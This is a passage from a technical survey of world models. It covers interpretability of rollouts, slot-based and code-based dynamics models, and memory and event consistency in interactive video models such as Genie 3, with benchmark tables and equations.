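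An observer comparing the latent states as a whole would probably have missed this. The model's predicted total change pointed in nearly the right direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.89, but the part related to speed was almost unrelated to the real effect and about twice as large as it should have been. A decoded rollout could therefore look convincing and still mislead an observer about why one action is better than another.

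The failure was less severe elsewhere. On the cheetah, five models of another type, PreJEPA, did about as well as a baseline that predicts no effect. On a task where a finger spins an object, one of three LeWM models had a negative R², and the other two scored 0.29 and 0.37, compared with at least 0.73 for real outcomes. LeWM also only narrowly passed the second stage on the cheetah, since the probe detected little of the real effect. Vakalis doesn't claim that these errors make planners fail, but the errors do make it unsafe to use a rollout as an explanation without testing the particular effect it is supposed to show.

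### Comparing decisions with and without search

Even an accurate tree may have had no effect on a particular move. Suppose MuZero's policy prior gives one action a probability of 90%, and the search then gives that action most of its visits. The tree will contain a sensible-looking line that supports the action, but MuZero would almost certainly have chosen it without searching. This may happen often, since removing search at test time made little difference in most tasks Hamrick and colleagues studied.

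Thinker offers a similar comparison. Its second network contains a base policy that learns to imitate the agent's real actions but doesn't use the rollouts. Chung, Anokhin and Krueger report scores for both on Atari:

| Game | Base policy | Full agent |
|---|---|---|
| Chopper Command | 43,691 | 843,973 |
| Seaquest | 32,992 | 432,855 |
| Breakout | 661 | 840 |
| Hero | 2,984 | 2,988 |
| Pong | 20.96 | 20.84 |

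In Seaquest, the rollouts clearly affect what the agent does, so they are worth reading as part of its decisions. In Hero and Pong, the rollouts can be just as detailed but make almost no difference to the score. This doesn't prove that the agent ignores them, because the base policy may have learned to reproduce the decisions that planning led to.

Scores also average over thousands of decisions, and a search that rarely changes a move may still change an important one. It would be more precise to run MuZero's policy prior and its full search on the same positions, then read the search trees where the two choose different actions. The values and visit counts in those trees should show why the search changed the move.

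## World models with separate objects or explicit rules

Researchers use probes and decoders to look for Breakout's ball in a latent state that has no designated place for it. They can instead build the latent state from parts that a person can name, such as one vector for the ball and one for the paddle, or write the game's rules as code. A researcher can then check each part separately by testing whether the ball's vector gives the right position, changes as the ball moves, and affects the agent's actions.

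### How slots divide a scene

In a slot-based model, the latent state is a fixed number of vectors called *slots*, each meant to represent one object or the background. In *SOLD*, Mosbach, Ewertz and colleagues (2024) built a Dreamer-like agent around such a model without using object labels.

SOLD's encoder first computes a feature vector for each location in the image. The slots then compete for these locations. If slot n matches location l with a score of $s_{n,l}$, its share of that location is

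$$A_{n,l}=\frac{e^{s_{n,l}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{m,l}}}$$

The shares at each location add up to 1, so one slot's share can rise only if another's falls. If two slots score 2 and 0 at a location, their shares are 88% and 12%. The model then updates each slot using the features at each location, weighted by the slot's share there. In the next frame, each slot starts from its previous value, which helps it track the same object.

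The dynamics network predicts the next slots in two alternating operations. One relates each slot to its own past, so that a moving ball keeps moving. The other passes information between slots, so that the ball can bounce off the paddle. Finally, a decoder turns each slot separately into an image $x_n$ and a mask $m_n$, and combines them:

$$\hat o=\sum_n m_n\odot x_n,\qquad \sum_n m_n=1\ \text{at every pixel}$$

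The masks show which pixels each slot accounts for. SOLD's loss compares predicted slots with encoded ones and decoded frames with real ones, so it includes both kinds of grounding loss. No term in the loss requires a slot to match an object, and competition between slots and the separate decoding of each slot only encourage it.

### C-SWM and its ranking scores

An early model of this kind, C-SWM, has no decoder. Kipf, van der Pol and Welling (2019), in *Contrastive Learning of Structured World Models*, trained it with a contrastive loss:

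$$\mathcal L=H+\max(0,\,1-\tilde H)$$

Here $H$ is the average squared distance between the predicted slots and the encoded slots of the real next state, and $\tilde H$ is the same distance for a state picked at random. The first term penalizes inaccurate predictions, and the second pushes unrelated states apart, which prevents the encoder from collapsing all states to the same slots.

To test their model, Kipf and colleagues ranked many encoded states by their distance from the model's prediction. The table shows how often the correct state came first. They also report the mean reciprocal rank, which gives half credit for second place, a third for third place and so on. In the 3D blocks environment, the agent moves blocks around a grid.

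| Environment | Model | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D blocks | C-SWM | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 3D blocks | C-SWM without information passing between slots | 99.9% | 96.3% | 86.0% |
| 3D blocks | Autoencoder with a single latent vector | 93.5% | 26.7% | 4.0% |
| Space Invaders | C-SWM, five slots | 48.5% | 16.8% | 11.8% |
| Space Invaders | C-SWM, one slot | 31.5% | 10.0% | 6.0% |
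| Pong | C-SWM, three slots | 34.8% | 12.8% | 9.5% |
| Pong | C-SWM, one slot | 36.5% | 18.3% | 11.5% |

On the grid, a plot of one block's slot reproduced the layout of the squares, and the model correctly predicted that a block can't move into an occupied square. In Pong, which has three obvious objects, a model with one slot did at least as well as a model with three.

A perfect ranking score doesn't guarantee meaningful slots. *Slot Structured World Models* (2024) describes a version of C-SWM that scored 100% at every horizon even though its encoder failed to give each object its own slot or represent useful information. Successive latent states were about 0.00001 apart. The score depends on which state is nearest, so it can't reveal either problem.

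### SOLD and OC-STORM against ordinary agents

Mosbach and colleagues tested SOLD on eight robot-arm tasks. In four, the target was red, or the reddest object present. In the other four, it was the odd one out, so the agent had to compare objects. The table gives average success rates over three training runs.

| Target | DreamerV3 | TD-MPC2 | SOLD without slots | SOLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red object | 81.7% | 84.2% | 55.1% | 89.4% |
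| Odd one out | 33.1% | 17.3% | 6.9% | 74.6% |

Slots helped most when the task was about relations between objects. When the target was red, DreamerV3 beat SOLD at pushing (97.1% to 82.8%) and picking up (96.7% to 85.8%). The version of SOLD without slots did far worse than DreamerV3, so the last two columns probably overstate how much slots would add to a well-designed ordinary agent.

The evidence that SOLD is interpretable is a set of pictures. In these examples, the slots keep following their objects through 50 predicted frames, and the actor attends to a goal marker that has been out of view for 15 steps. Mosbach and colleagues don't measure how often either happens. Attention to a slot also doesn't show that changing the slot would change the action.

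In *Object-Centric World Models from Few-Shot Annotations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Jelley and colleagues (2025) instead have a person mark the important objects in 6 to 12 frames of a game. A pretrained segmentation network then tracks the objects and produces a vector for each. Their agent, OC-STORM, extends STORM, the agent whose frozen Pong model had an unresponsive paddle, by using these vectors as well as the ordinary image. The first four rows of the table give Atari 100k scores as a percentage of human performance, and the rest give game points.

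| | STORM | OC-STORM |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of 26 games | 114.2% | 134.8% |
| Median of 26 games | 42.5% | 43.8% |
| 13 games where the network finds every important object | 147.7% | 186.2% |
| 13 other games | 80.8% | 83.4% |
| Pong | 18 | 21 |
| Breakout | 41 | 52 |
| Hero | 11,434 | 6,441 |

We would expect this split between the two groups of games if the object vectors caused the improvement. But one game, Krull, accounts for more than half of the rise in the overall mean, and the median hardly changed. The benefit may be larger where backgrounds are complicated. In boss fights from Hollow Knight, a modern game with busy scenery, OC-STORM learned faster than STORM and usually ended with higher returns.

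### Planning and searching with slots

Donninelli and Panizon (2026), in *GOLeWM*, extend LeWM with slots that they train without reconstructing images. The planner looks for actions that bring each predicted slot $\hat s^k$ close to the same slot in the goal image:

$$J=\sum_k\lVert \hat s^k-s^k_{\text{goal}}\rVert^2$$

| Planner | Two rooms | Reacher | PushT | Cube | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
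| LeWM | 84.3% | 82.7% | 84.7% | 67.3% | 79.8% |
| DINO-WM (pretrained image features, no slots) | 100.0% | 79.0% | 74.0% | 86.0% | 84.8% |
| Slots trained by reconstruction | 99.8% | 84.7% | 81.0% | 63.9% | 82.3% |
| GOLeWM, planning with one vector for the scene | 89.8% | 83.0% | 88.1% | 71.3% | 83.1% |
| GOLeWM, planning with slots | 99.8% | 83.6% | 96.1% | 92.0% | 92.9% |

The last two rows come from the same trained models, so planning with slots seems to add about ten points, although the two planners also use different prediction networks. The gain is largest on Cube (20.7 points), where a robot arm must move a cube, and close to zero on Reacher. Donninelli and Panizon also found that, on PushT, linear probes recovered positions more accurately from GOLeWM's slots than from the other models they compared.

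In *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and colleagues (2026) combine slots with MuZero-style tree search. They train the dynamics function of their agent, COMET, to match the slots of the real next observation. MuZero's loss doesn't include this comparison. Across eight tasks, COMET had the highest average score early in training. It did best on simple scenes with one target and several distractors. A version of Dreamer with slots did better than COMET on two robot tasks, lifting a block and pushing a cube.

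COMET also gives each slot a score for its relevance to the decision. Vakhitov and colleagues show these scores in pictures and warn that the scores are learned weights, not measured causal effects. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) shows predicted masks beside what happened, but its examples come from successful plans, so they don't show how the predictions look when a plan fails.

### Slots that split, merge or swap

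SOLD split the robot arm across three slots, with no obvious harm. Merging different things into one slot is a more serious problem. COMET's encoder sometimes did this with the cube and the background, which Vakhitov and colleagues think limited its results on the robot tasks. *Spotlighting Task-Relevant Features* (2026) found that slots merged when a scene contained more things than the model had slots. Adding slots reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

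Swapped slots can mislead a planner even if every slot is accurate. Suppose one slot gives the pusher's position as 3, another gives the block's as 7, and both objects are already at their goal positions. If the encoder swaps the two slots when it encodes the goal image, the squared distance that GOLeWM's planner minimizes rises from 0 to (3 − 7)² + (7 − 3)² = 32, and the planner will try to move both objects. To prevent this, Donninelli and Panizon added a loss that encourages each slot to pick out similar visual content in every image.

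Slots that separate objects more cleanly tend to go with better plans. Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues (2026), in *Better Slots, Better Worlds*, saved a slot encoder at several points in its training and built a PushT planner on each version. Planning success correlated at 0.96 with a standard score for how well the slots separated objects, although the gains levelled off once separation was good. Other qualities of the encoder probably also improved during training, so better separation may not explain all of the improvement in planning.

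In the same study, a planner succeeded 74.7% of the time with an encoder that visibly broke objects into fragments and mixed them with the background, compared with 84.7% with the cleaner encoder. With an added reading of the pusher's own state and a training task that hid some slots, the first encoder reached 85.3%. A planner can therefore succeed when its slots don't correspond to anything a person would recognize, so its success is weak evidence that the slots match real objects.

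Slots may also contribute less to robustness than they seem to. When Nazirjonov and colleagues changed the objects' appearance, their slot-based planner's performance dropped the least and LeWM's collapsed. DINO-WM, which has no slots but starts from similar pretrained features, had only a moderate drop. Every model failed when the objects changed shape, which alters how they move on contact.

### Human labels, bad dynamics and scenes without clear objects

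A person marks the objects that OC-STORM represents, so finding a vector for the ball in its latent state doesn't show whether the agent would have discovered the ball on its own. The loss that Lu and colleagues applied to Pong's ball has the same limitation. If the person marking objects for OC-STORM leaves out something important, the agent can get that information only from the ordinary image.

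Models without labels avoid this but can divide the scene in unhelpful ways. In *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a spare slot represented the horizon when few objects were in view. In one version of the paper's model, the background slot kept traces of other objects, and the paper suggests that the policy made bad decisions because it relied on those traces.

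A world model can separate objects well and still get their behavior wrong. In *When Object-Centric World Models Meet Policy Learning*, Ferraro, Nakano and colleagues (2025) trained DLPWM, a model that gives each object explicit numbers for its position, depth and size, plus a description of its appearance. It reconstructed images and predicted 15 steps about as accurately as DreamerV3, but policies trained with it earned less reward. They learned to reach a block but struggled to grasp and lift it.

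Ferraro and colleagues examined 39 moments when the arm touched the block. In the latent state, the block's position, size and appearance began to change up to ten frames before contact, while the real block was still unaffected. They suspect that this disturbance confused the policy, but they had only two training runs and didn't test a fix, so the cause remains uncertain. Accurate images clearly didn't prevent the problem, which arose around contact, the moment that matters most for lifting.

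A similar failure occurs when training data lack a situation that the task requires. Mosbach and colleagues trained SOLD's encoder on random actions, which rarely lift a block. When they then froze the encoder, lifted blocks dissolved in its reconstructions. Training the encoder further on the agent's own experience fixed this.

Some scenes don't divide naturally into a few objects. *World Models* (2026), a survey, points out that slot models assume they do, and that the number of interactions grows with the square of the number of slots. Going from 10 slots to 100 raises the number of pairs from 45 to 4,950. C-SWM's encoder also can't tell identical objects apart, and OC-STORM's segmentation network may fail to separate them. Zhang and colleagues found object vectors poorly suited to walls and open paths, which is why OC-STORM keeps the ordinary image.

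COMET's test on a shooting game in which monsters keep advancing is the closest these experiments came to testing a crowd. COMET did about as well as its competitors, with no clear gain from slots. None of the experiments involved fluids.

### Rules written as code

A model's dynamics can also take the form of a program. *PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, 2025) combines hundreds of short Python programs, each describing one regularity of an Atari game. The input is a list of objects with their positions and velocities.

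The system shows a language model a few moments of play as text and asks what might explain each change. It then asks for a small program for each explanation. One of the resulting rules for Montezuma's Revenge, a platform game, comes to this in simplified form:

```
if action == "NOOP" and player touches conveyor_belt:
    player.velocity_x = -1
```

"NOOP" means the player does nothing, so under this rule, a conveyor belt carries an idle player to the left. A person can check the rule against the game and could change −1 to 1 for a belt that runs the other way.

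The system turns each rule into a probability distribution with a peak at the value the rule predicts. A rule that doesn't apply gives every value the same probability. The full model multiplies the distributions, each raised to the power of a learned weight θ:

$$p(o_{t+1}\mid\text{history})\;\propto\;\prod_i p_i(o_{t+1}\mid\text{history})^{\theta_i}$$

Suppose the player's velocity can be −1, 0 or 1. One rule, with a weight of 2, gives −1 a probability of 0.9 and the other values 0.05 each. A second rule, with a weight of 1, gives 0 a probability of 0.9 and the other values 0.05 each. The model raises each probability to the power of its rule's weight and multiplies the results, which gives 0.0405 for −1, 0.00225 for 0 and 0.000125 for 1. After rescaling these to sum to 1, it gives −1 a probability of about 94%. Training chooses the weights that make the observed play most likely, and the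 system deletes rules whose weights fall below 0.01.

PoE-World averaged −12.3 in Pong after a demonstration of under 1,000 frames and at most 3,000 further steps of play. PPO, a standard method without a world model, scored −21 after 100,000 steps and 17 after 20 million. In Montezuma's Revenge, PoE-World's planner collected a key worth 100 points in five of nine attempts, while PPO scored nothing after 20 million steps. The planner also got the key in a rearranged version of the level without a new demonstration.

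The rules were far from complete. On random frames of Montezuma's Revenge, the model predicted the whole next observation correctly only 31% of the time, and individual attributes of moving objects 76% of the time. Extra constraints that exclude impossible scenes, such as a player whose feet aren't level with the belt, barely changed this accuracy, but without them only two of nine attempts succeeded.

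PoE-World also provides little evidence on whether an agent can extract the state from a screen, because a separate tool reads the objects from the console's memory. Piriyakulkij and colleagues had to correct that tool by hand for each game. Each rule is easy to read, but the model for Montezuma's Revenge has more than 4,000 lines, so its overall behaviour is much harder to follow.

Later systems vary the design. In *One Life to Learn* (2025), each rule predicts only a small part of the next state, such as the player's health. *Mind-Studio* (2026) writes one program for a whole game and reports that it predicts 48.7% of next states correctly, compared with 0.3% for PoE-World. *Code World Model* (2026) uses a program to hold the state and a video model to draw it.

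Planning in a readable world model can lead to worse play than choosing actions directly. In the Pong comparison in *Code to Control* (2026), PoE-World scored −17, while a program that chose actions directly scored 18.

### Programs with the wrong mechanism

A program can model a simple game exactly. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) describes a language model that wrote a program for Connect Four from the rules and some sample games. The program predicted every tested move correctly, and tree search using it won 29 games to 1 against the same language model playing directly. Complexity is the main obstacle. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) reports that a language model with 7 billion parameters could no longer model a world correctly in a single program once the world had more than about eight interacting rules.

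Clear code can also describe the wrong mechanism. *VisualPatchWorld* (2026) gives the example of a robot arm with two joints. The joint angles θ₁ and θ₂ and the lengths of the two links determine where the fingertip is:

$$x=l_1\cos\theta_1+l_2\cos(\theta_1+\theta_2),\qquad y=l_1\sin\theta_1+l_2\sin(\theta_1+\theta_2)$$

Three language models, used with several existing methods, all wrote programs that moved the fingertip directly, as if it weren't attached to the arm. Such a program has sensible variable names and may predict small movements well, but it can put the fingertip where the arm can't reach. Better constants won't fix this, because the program doesn't link the fingertip to the joints.

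*VisualPatchWorld* therefore asks the language model for several programs with different mechanisms, fits each program's constants to recorded data, and keeps the program with the smallest error over many steps on held-out data. This can reject a program that lets the fingertip move freely, but only if another candidate includes the joints.

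## Whether large interactive video models keep a consistent world

Most interactive video models have no record of objects that are out of sight, whereas a slot model or a program can keep one. They generate what a user would see while moving through a scene, and nothing in their design fixes where a chair is once the camera has turned away from it. Researchers therefore test them by moving the camera away, bringing it back and comparing the views before and after. The best models now reproduce a still scene well after a short camera movement, but several of them stop events that were in progress when the camera moved away.

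### Generating the next frames from recent ones

An interactive video model learns to predict the next frame x from a window of recent frames and the user's actions a:

$$x_{t+1}\sim p\big(x_{t+1}\mid x_{t-W+1},\dots,x_t,\;a_{t-W+1},\dots,a_t\big)$$

Here W is the length of the *context*, as the window is called. In practice the network works on compressed frames and often generates a chunk of several frames at once. It then adds the chunk to its context, drops the oldest frames and continues. Since each chunk builds on earlier output, errors can compound as they do in latent rollouts.

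If a user looks at a table with a red cup on it, then looks away for longer than the context window covers, no frame in the context will show the cup when the user turns back. Unless the model has stored information about the cup in some other form, it can only generate a plausible table, perhaps with a blue cup or no cup.

A longer window delays the problem but takes more compute. One minute of video at 24 frames per second is 1,440 frames, and the compute needed to run a standard transformer over a whole sequence grows with the square of its length.

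### Storing what has left the view

One alternative is to retrieve old frames by viewpoint. The model saves past frames along with the camera's position and direction. Before it generates a new chunk, it picks the saved frames that overlap most with the coming view and puts them back into the context. When the user turns back to the table, the model can copy the cup from a frame several minutes old. But that frame shows the cup as it was, so retrieval helps less if someone has been filling it since.

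A model can also compress the past into a memory of fixed size. Laird and Clark (2025), in *On Memory*, compared four ways of storing the past and five ways of feeding it back into a transformer. The best store was a matrix C, which the model updates at every step:

$$C_t=f_t\,C_{t-1}+i_t\,v_t k_t^{\top}$$

The vector v is the content to store, and k is the key the model stores it under. The number f controls how much old content the model keeps, and i controls how much new content it adds. To read the memory, the model multiplies C by a query vector, which returns mostly the content whose keys resemble the query. This memory gave more accurate recall than a plain buffer of recent latent states. Laird and Clark used a single maze environment and didn't test whether better recall led to better decisions.

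Other systems build an explicit 3D reconstruction from the frames and project it into each new view. This reliably keeps static objects such as buildings in place but is less suited to things that move. Some systems instead keep a symbolic list of objects and their properties.

Models usually differ in much more than their memory, so the most useful comparison holds the model fixed. In *WorldMemBench*, Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested one model, LingBot-World-v2, with three kinds of access to its past. All scores range from 0 to 1.

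| What the model can use | Person's identity | Object's appearance | Scene's appearance | Event has progressed on return | Seconds per video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history | 0.534 | 0.564 | 0.694 | 0.667 | 322 |
| Recent frames and frames from a similar viewpoint | 0.547 | 0.531 | 0.687 | 0.725 | 263 |
| Recent frames only | 0.392 | 0.426 | 0.610 | 0.667 | 260 |

Retrieving past frames worked better than using only recent frames on all 11 measures of memory in the study. It also worked better than using the whole history on several measures, even though the whole history includes every frame that could be retrieved. Old frames contain earlier errors, so the model may sometimes do better when it is given fewer of those frames.

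### Genie 3 and Genie 4

Google DeepMind's Genie 3 generates a world from a text description, and a user can walk through it in real time. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) report in *Genie 3* that these worlds stay largely consistent for several minutes, with visual memory reaching back about one minute. In their example, trees beside a building look the same when they come back into view. Genie 3 has no explicit 3D representation, and Parker-Holder and Fruchter describe its consistency as emerging from training.

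They also list Genie 3's limits. A session lasts only a few minutes, and an agent can perform only a narrow range of actions. The model can't reproduce real places with perfect accuracy, has trouble with several independent agents in one world, and often renders legible text only if the description supplied it. *Create your own worlds*, Google DeepMind's page for the public prototype, likewise says that memory for a user's changes lasts up to a minute. Rivas, Breece and Chambers (2026) announced the prototype's opening to US subscribers in January 2026 in *Project Genie*.

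Genie 4 followed in October 2026. It is available only to selected testers (Gangwar, *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*, 2026). The maximum length of an experience has doubled from one minute to about two (gen-ai.news, *Google’s next Genie AI model generates more realistic experiences*, 2026). That is less than the several minutes reported for Genie 3, so the figures probably describe product limits, not how long each world stays consistent. Genie 4 uses Gemini language models in the background to keep the simulation consistent, but longer sessions still show visible flaws (gen-ai.news, *Google Deepmind's Genie 4 puts a modern spin on agent designs*, 2026). Google acknowledges that objects and details can drift (Popular AI, *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through*, 2026). None of the benchmarks below covers Genie 4.

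### Separating memory from accumulated error

A model may show the wrong room when the camera returns because it has lost the room from memory, because it turned the camera too far, or because its images degraded too much along the way for any memory to help. *SceneMemBench* (Si, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) separates these causes by giving every model the same true history.

Si and colleagues recorded 600 camera paths through 33 scenes built with a game engine. For each path, the model receives the real frames up to a fixed point and generates only the short final stretch, in which the camera turns back to something it has already shown. The researchers then compare the last generated frame with the engine's frame. All models start from the same correct frames, so the result depends much less on earlier errors.

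In half of the tasks, the camera returns to a view that is already in the history. For example, the model receives the first 270 degrees of a full circle and has to generate the rest. In the other half, the camera shows the same part of the scene from a new position. For example, the model receives frames of a walk from A to B and has to generate the view from B back towards A. Copying an old frame is not enough in these tasks, because the sizes and angles of objects have changed, and so has which objects hide others.

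Another 60 cases test the whole process. The video model gets one image and a list of actions, and generates every later frame itself. A vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) then compares the first frame with the one generated on return to the starting view. The table shows how well each video model recovers the content of the scene. Only numbers in the same column are comparable, because the scores with a true history are similarities computed by an image-recognition network, while the others are ratings from 0 to 1.

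| Model | True history, seen view | True history, new view | Own history, seen view | Own history, new view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genie 3 | – | – | 0.947 | 0.770 |
| HY-WorldPlay | 0.929 | 0.699 | 0.907 | 0.717 |
| Matrix-Game 3 | 0.884 | 0.754 | 0.857 | 0.633 |
| Happy Oyster | – | – | 0.833 | 0.637 |
| Matrix-Game 3.5 | 0.769 | 0.569 | 0.683 | 0.243 |
| LingBot-World-v2 | 0.775 | 0.557 | 0.390 | 0.413 |
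| SANA-WM | 0.625 | 0.332 | 0.267 | 0.337 |
| Zing-World 0.5 | 0.801 | 0.663 | 0.193 | 0.213 |

Zing-World ranks third of six models at recovering a previously seen view when given a true history, but last when it has to generate the history itself, so memory is not its main weakness. Matrix-Game 3.5 shows the same gap in geometry. Given a true history, it recovers depth and surface directions from new viewpoints better than any other model, but its geometry rating is only 0.130 when it generates the whole path. Ranking the models on full rollouts alone would have hidden both strengths.

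Si and colleagues also score the columns for seen and new views slightly differently, allowing a reference frame slightly before the end of the path for seen views. When they applied one rule to both, new viewpoints were generally harder. Genie 3 has the best average on every rating for complete rollouts, but its rating for geometry from new viewpoints is only 0.520, and in some failures the camera returns to a different scene.

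A low score on a full rollout can still come from a wrong turn, because the check before scoring confirms only that the camera moved, not that it followed the instructions. In the 33 recorded scenes, only the camera moves, so a model that keeps everything else still would lose no points there.

### Still scenes, unfinished events and repeated returns

WorldMemBench tests both kinds of memory. In 200 of its 260 cases, the camera leaves and revisits people, objects or places that should stay the same. The other 60 each describe an event that should continue while the camera is away. Zhou and colleagues ran nine models on all 260 cases.

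| Model | Person's identity | Object's appearance | Scene's appearance | Events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HY-WorldPlay | 0.828 | 0.879 | 0.947 | 0.294 |
| Matrix-Game 3 | 0.483 | 0.612 | 0.782 | 0.046 |
| Evoke | 0.550 | 0.710 | 0.762 | 0.706 |
| LingBot-World | 0.393 | 0.448 | 0.728 | 0.808 |
| LingBot-World-v2 | 0.534 | 0.564 | 0.694 | 0.696 |
| YUME | 0.298 | 0.531 | 0.682 | 0.775 |
| Matrix-Game 3.5 | 0.019 | 0.471 | 0.620 | 0.240 |
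| DreamX-World | 0.286 | 0.569 | 0.610 | 0.563 |
| SANA-WM | 0.134 | 0.328 | 0.537 | 0.415 |

HY-WorldPlay does best on these three measures and on the other four for unchanging content. The two models that preserve a scene's appearance best are among the three worst at handling events. Evoke does fairly well at both, though, so a model doesn't have to give up one for the other.

HY-WorldPlay's low score for events needs some unpacking. For each case, a vision-language model first judges whether the event visibly starts before the camera leaves. If it doesn't, all eight questions about the event count as wrong. HY-WorldPlay started only 31.7% of the events, or 19 of 60. Its overall score of 0.294 means that it got about 93% of the questions right in those 19 cases. Its trouble on this benchmark is almost entirely in getting events going, and once they have started it seems to continue them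 well. (The 19 may also be the easiest events.)

In tests of unchanging content, Zhou and colleagues also sent the camera away and back three times and compared each return view with the original. Between the first and third return, the nine models' average scores fell by 0.229 for objects' appearance and 0.217 for people's identity, so a single successful return is weak evidence that a model will keep its world consistent.

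Some of this decline comes from the camera's rotation errors, which grew with each turn. But the scores for scenes also fell, by 0.135 to 0.152, in the cases where the camera had correctly left and come back. The remaining decline is probably because the models generate each stretch of video from their own earlier output, so a mistake on the first return becomes part of the history for the third. Changing direction also lowered the score for a scene's appearance, which dropped by a further 0.152 when the second trip went up and down instead of left and right.

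### Models that freeze what they can't show

*STEVO-Bench*, from *Out of Sight, Out of Mind?* (Ma, Liufu and Gkioxari, 2026), focuses on events that continue out of sight, such as water filling a glass or a match burning down. In its 225 tasks, the camera turns away, something blocks the view or the lights go out. Ma, Liufu and Gkioxari discarded videos in which the event never started or was never hidden. For the remaining videos, they report the percentage in which the event progressed while hidden and the percentage in which nothing vanished, jumped or changed shape without cause.

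| Model | Event moved on | Scene stayed coherent |
|---|---|---|
| Veo 3 | 17.4% | 66.5% |
| Sora 2 Pro | 13.1% | 69.7% |
| LingBot-World | 3.4% | 76.3% |
| Genie 3 | 2.9% | 27.3% |
| GEN3C | 0.0% | 82.4% |
| HY-WorldPlay | 0.0% | 88.2% |

Veo 3 and Sora 2 Pro generate video clips from text and images, and the other four let a user control the camera. Of those four, the two with the most coherent scenes never continued an event. GEN3C stores its scene in 3D, which favours things that don't move. Ma and colleagues also tried VMem, which retrieves past views and tended to bring objects back unchanged.

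Poor modeling of how water pours or matches burn can't explain all of this, because Veo 3 and Sora 2 Pro continued the event 84.6% of the time when Ma and colleagues left it in view. The researchers suspect the camera-controlled models' training data, much of which shows a camera moving through rendered scenes where nothing else moves. A model could learn from such videos that the rest of the scene stays still when the camera turns. In some videos by Genie 3 and LingBot-World, an event did continue, but the camera then didn't turn as commanded.

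The two benchmarks give very different results for some models. LingBot-World continued 3.4% of events in Ma and colleagues' benchmark but scored 0.775 for progress in WorldMemBench. HY-WorldPlay continued none of Ma and colleagues' events, even after they had removed those that never started, but did well on its 19 events in WorldMemBench. The benchmarks use different tasks, judging models and rules. For instance, Ma and colleagues count progress only if three runs of the judge agree. Both benchmarks support the conclusion that a model can keep a scene stable without continuing the events in it, but neither reliably measures how often a given model freezes events.

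Stability can also inflate scores for memory. If the camera barely moves, the "return" will look like the start whatever the model has stored. To correct for this, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *R2M-Bench*, compare the similarity on return with two other similarities from the same video:

$$\text{NMR}=\frac{s_{\text{return}}-s_{\text{ordinary}}}{s_{\text{near}}-s_{\text{ordinary}}}$$

The ordinary pair of frames is as far apart in time as the return pair but involves no return, and the near pair is only a few frames apart. Suppose one model hardly moves, with similarities of 0.95 on return, 0.94 for ordinary pairs and 0.97 for near pairs. Its ratio is (0.95 − 0.94)/(0.97 − 0.94), or 0.33. Another model turns right round and back, with similarities of 0.80, 0.50 and 0.90, so its ratio is (0.80 − 0.50)/(0.90 − 0.50), or 0.75. The first model has the higher raw similarity on return but the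 lower ratio.

Across seven models, the correlation with the amount of motion was −0.207 for plain similarity on return and 0.072 for the ratio. The four models that retrieve old frames ranked highest, but they also differ from the rest in size and training, and the top-scoring one comes from the team that built the benchmark.

### What scores for frames leave open

All four benchmarks score the frames a model generates. Gu and colleagues say that their measure concerns behaviour and doesn't reveal the mechanism behind it. A model may correctly show a red cup on a table because it stored a record of the cup, copied an earlier frame, or generated an object common on tables that happened to be right. An incorrect frame doesn't prove that the model had lost the cup, since the information may have been in its context while the network failed to draw it.

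Events that continue out of view are also hard to check. If a car drives behind a building, many later positions look natural, but only one or a few are consistent with its speed. *World Observer* (2026) points out that a vision-language model can rate whether a reappearance looks natural but can't verify where the object went. Its method generates a panoramic video alongside the user's view to keep a record of what the user can't see.

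SceneMemBench avoids part of this problem by comparing the models' frames with the game engine's. Si and colleagues also altered the stored history in a few cases to check that the models depended on what they were shown early on, which comes closer to testing whether the models use the information they store. To find out whether a model has a state for the hidden car, researchers would need to probe its stored context for the car's position while the car is out of view, then edit the stored position and see where the car reappears.

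### Keeping the state in an engine

Another response is to stop asking the video model to remember. In Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Programmable World Model*, an ordinary program keeps the state, and the video model only draws it:

$$s_t\;\xrightarrow{\text{engine}}\;s_{t+1}\;\xrightarrow{\text{projection}}\;M_{t+1}\;\xrightarrow{\text{video model}}\;x_{t+1}$$

The state s lists every character and object, along with a box marking its place in 3D space and properties such as health. A language model writes the rules for a scene from a user's description, and the engine applies them at each step, even to things out of view. The system then projects the boxes into the camera's view as a map M, which marks where each thing should appear, what it is and which way it is moving. The video model fills in the rest, such as faces, cloth and how bodies fall. In one demonstration, the camera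 turned round and revealed three characters that the engine had placed behind it at the start.

On 50 short combat scenes, the number of living characters the model showed on screen matched the engine's count in 94% of sampled frames, compared with 40.75% for LingBot-World-v2 and 32% for YUME. When the engine recorded a death, the model showed a dead character afterwards 98% of the time, compared with 8% for LingBot-World-v2 and 58% for YUME. The comparison favors the model because it received a map of where everyone stood, while the other two received only text prompts about each event. The test for deaths is also lenient, because it counts any dead character, even the wrong one.

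These figures measure how faithfully the video follows the engine, not whether the engine's rules are right. A bad rule will produce a consistent but false world. The engine's state is readable by design, so a person can check it, as with PoE-World's programs, but a person or a language model has to write down everything that matters.

### Training an agent inside a video model

People exploring a generated world can overlook an inconsistency, such as a cup that changes colour, but an agent trained in that world will learn from the model's errors too. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, an agent that learns Minecraft from recorded human play and practises inside its own video model.

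"Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models" reports a test of whether actions have the right effects. A person played inside each model, without the real game, and attempted 16 tasks such as placing blocks and using tools. They completed 14 in Dreamer 4's model and 5 in the large version of Oasis, an earlier video model of Minecraft. This is a much harder test than judging whether a video looks right, because the model has to respond correctly to whatever the player does next. But 16 tasks is a small test, and short tasks require little memory. Dreamer 4's context covers only 9.6 seconds, so a house that the player left half a minute ago can be gone when they return.

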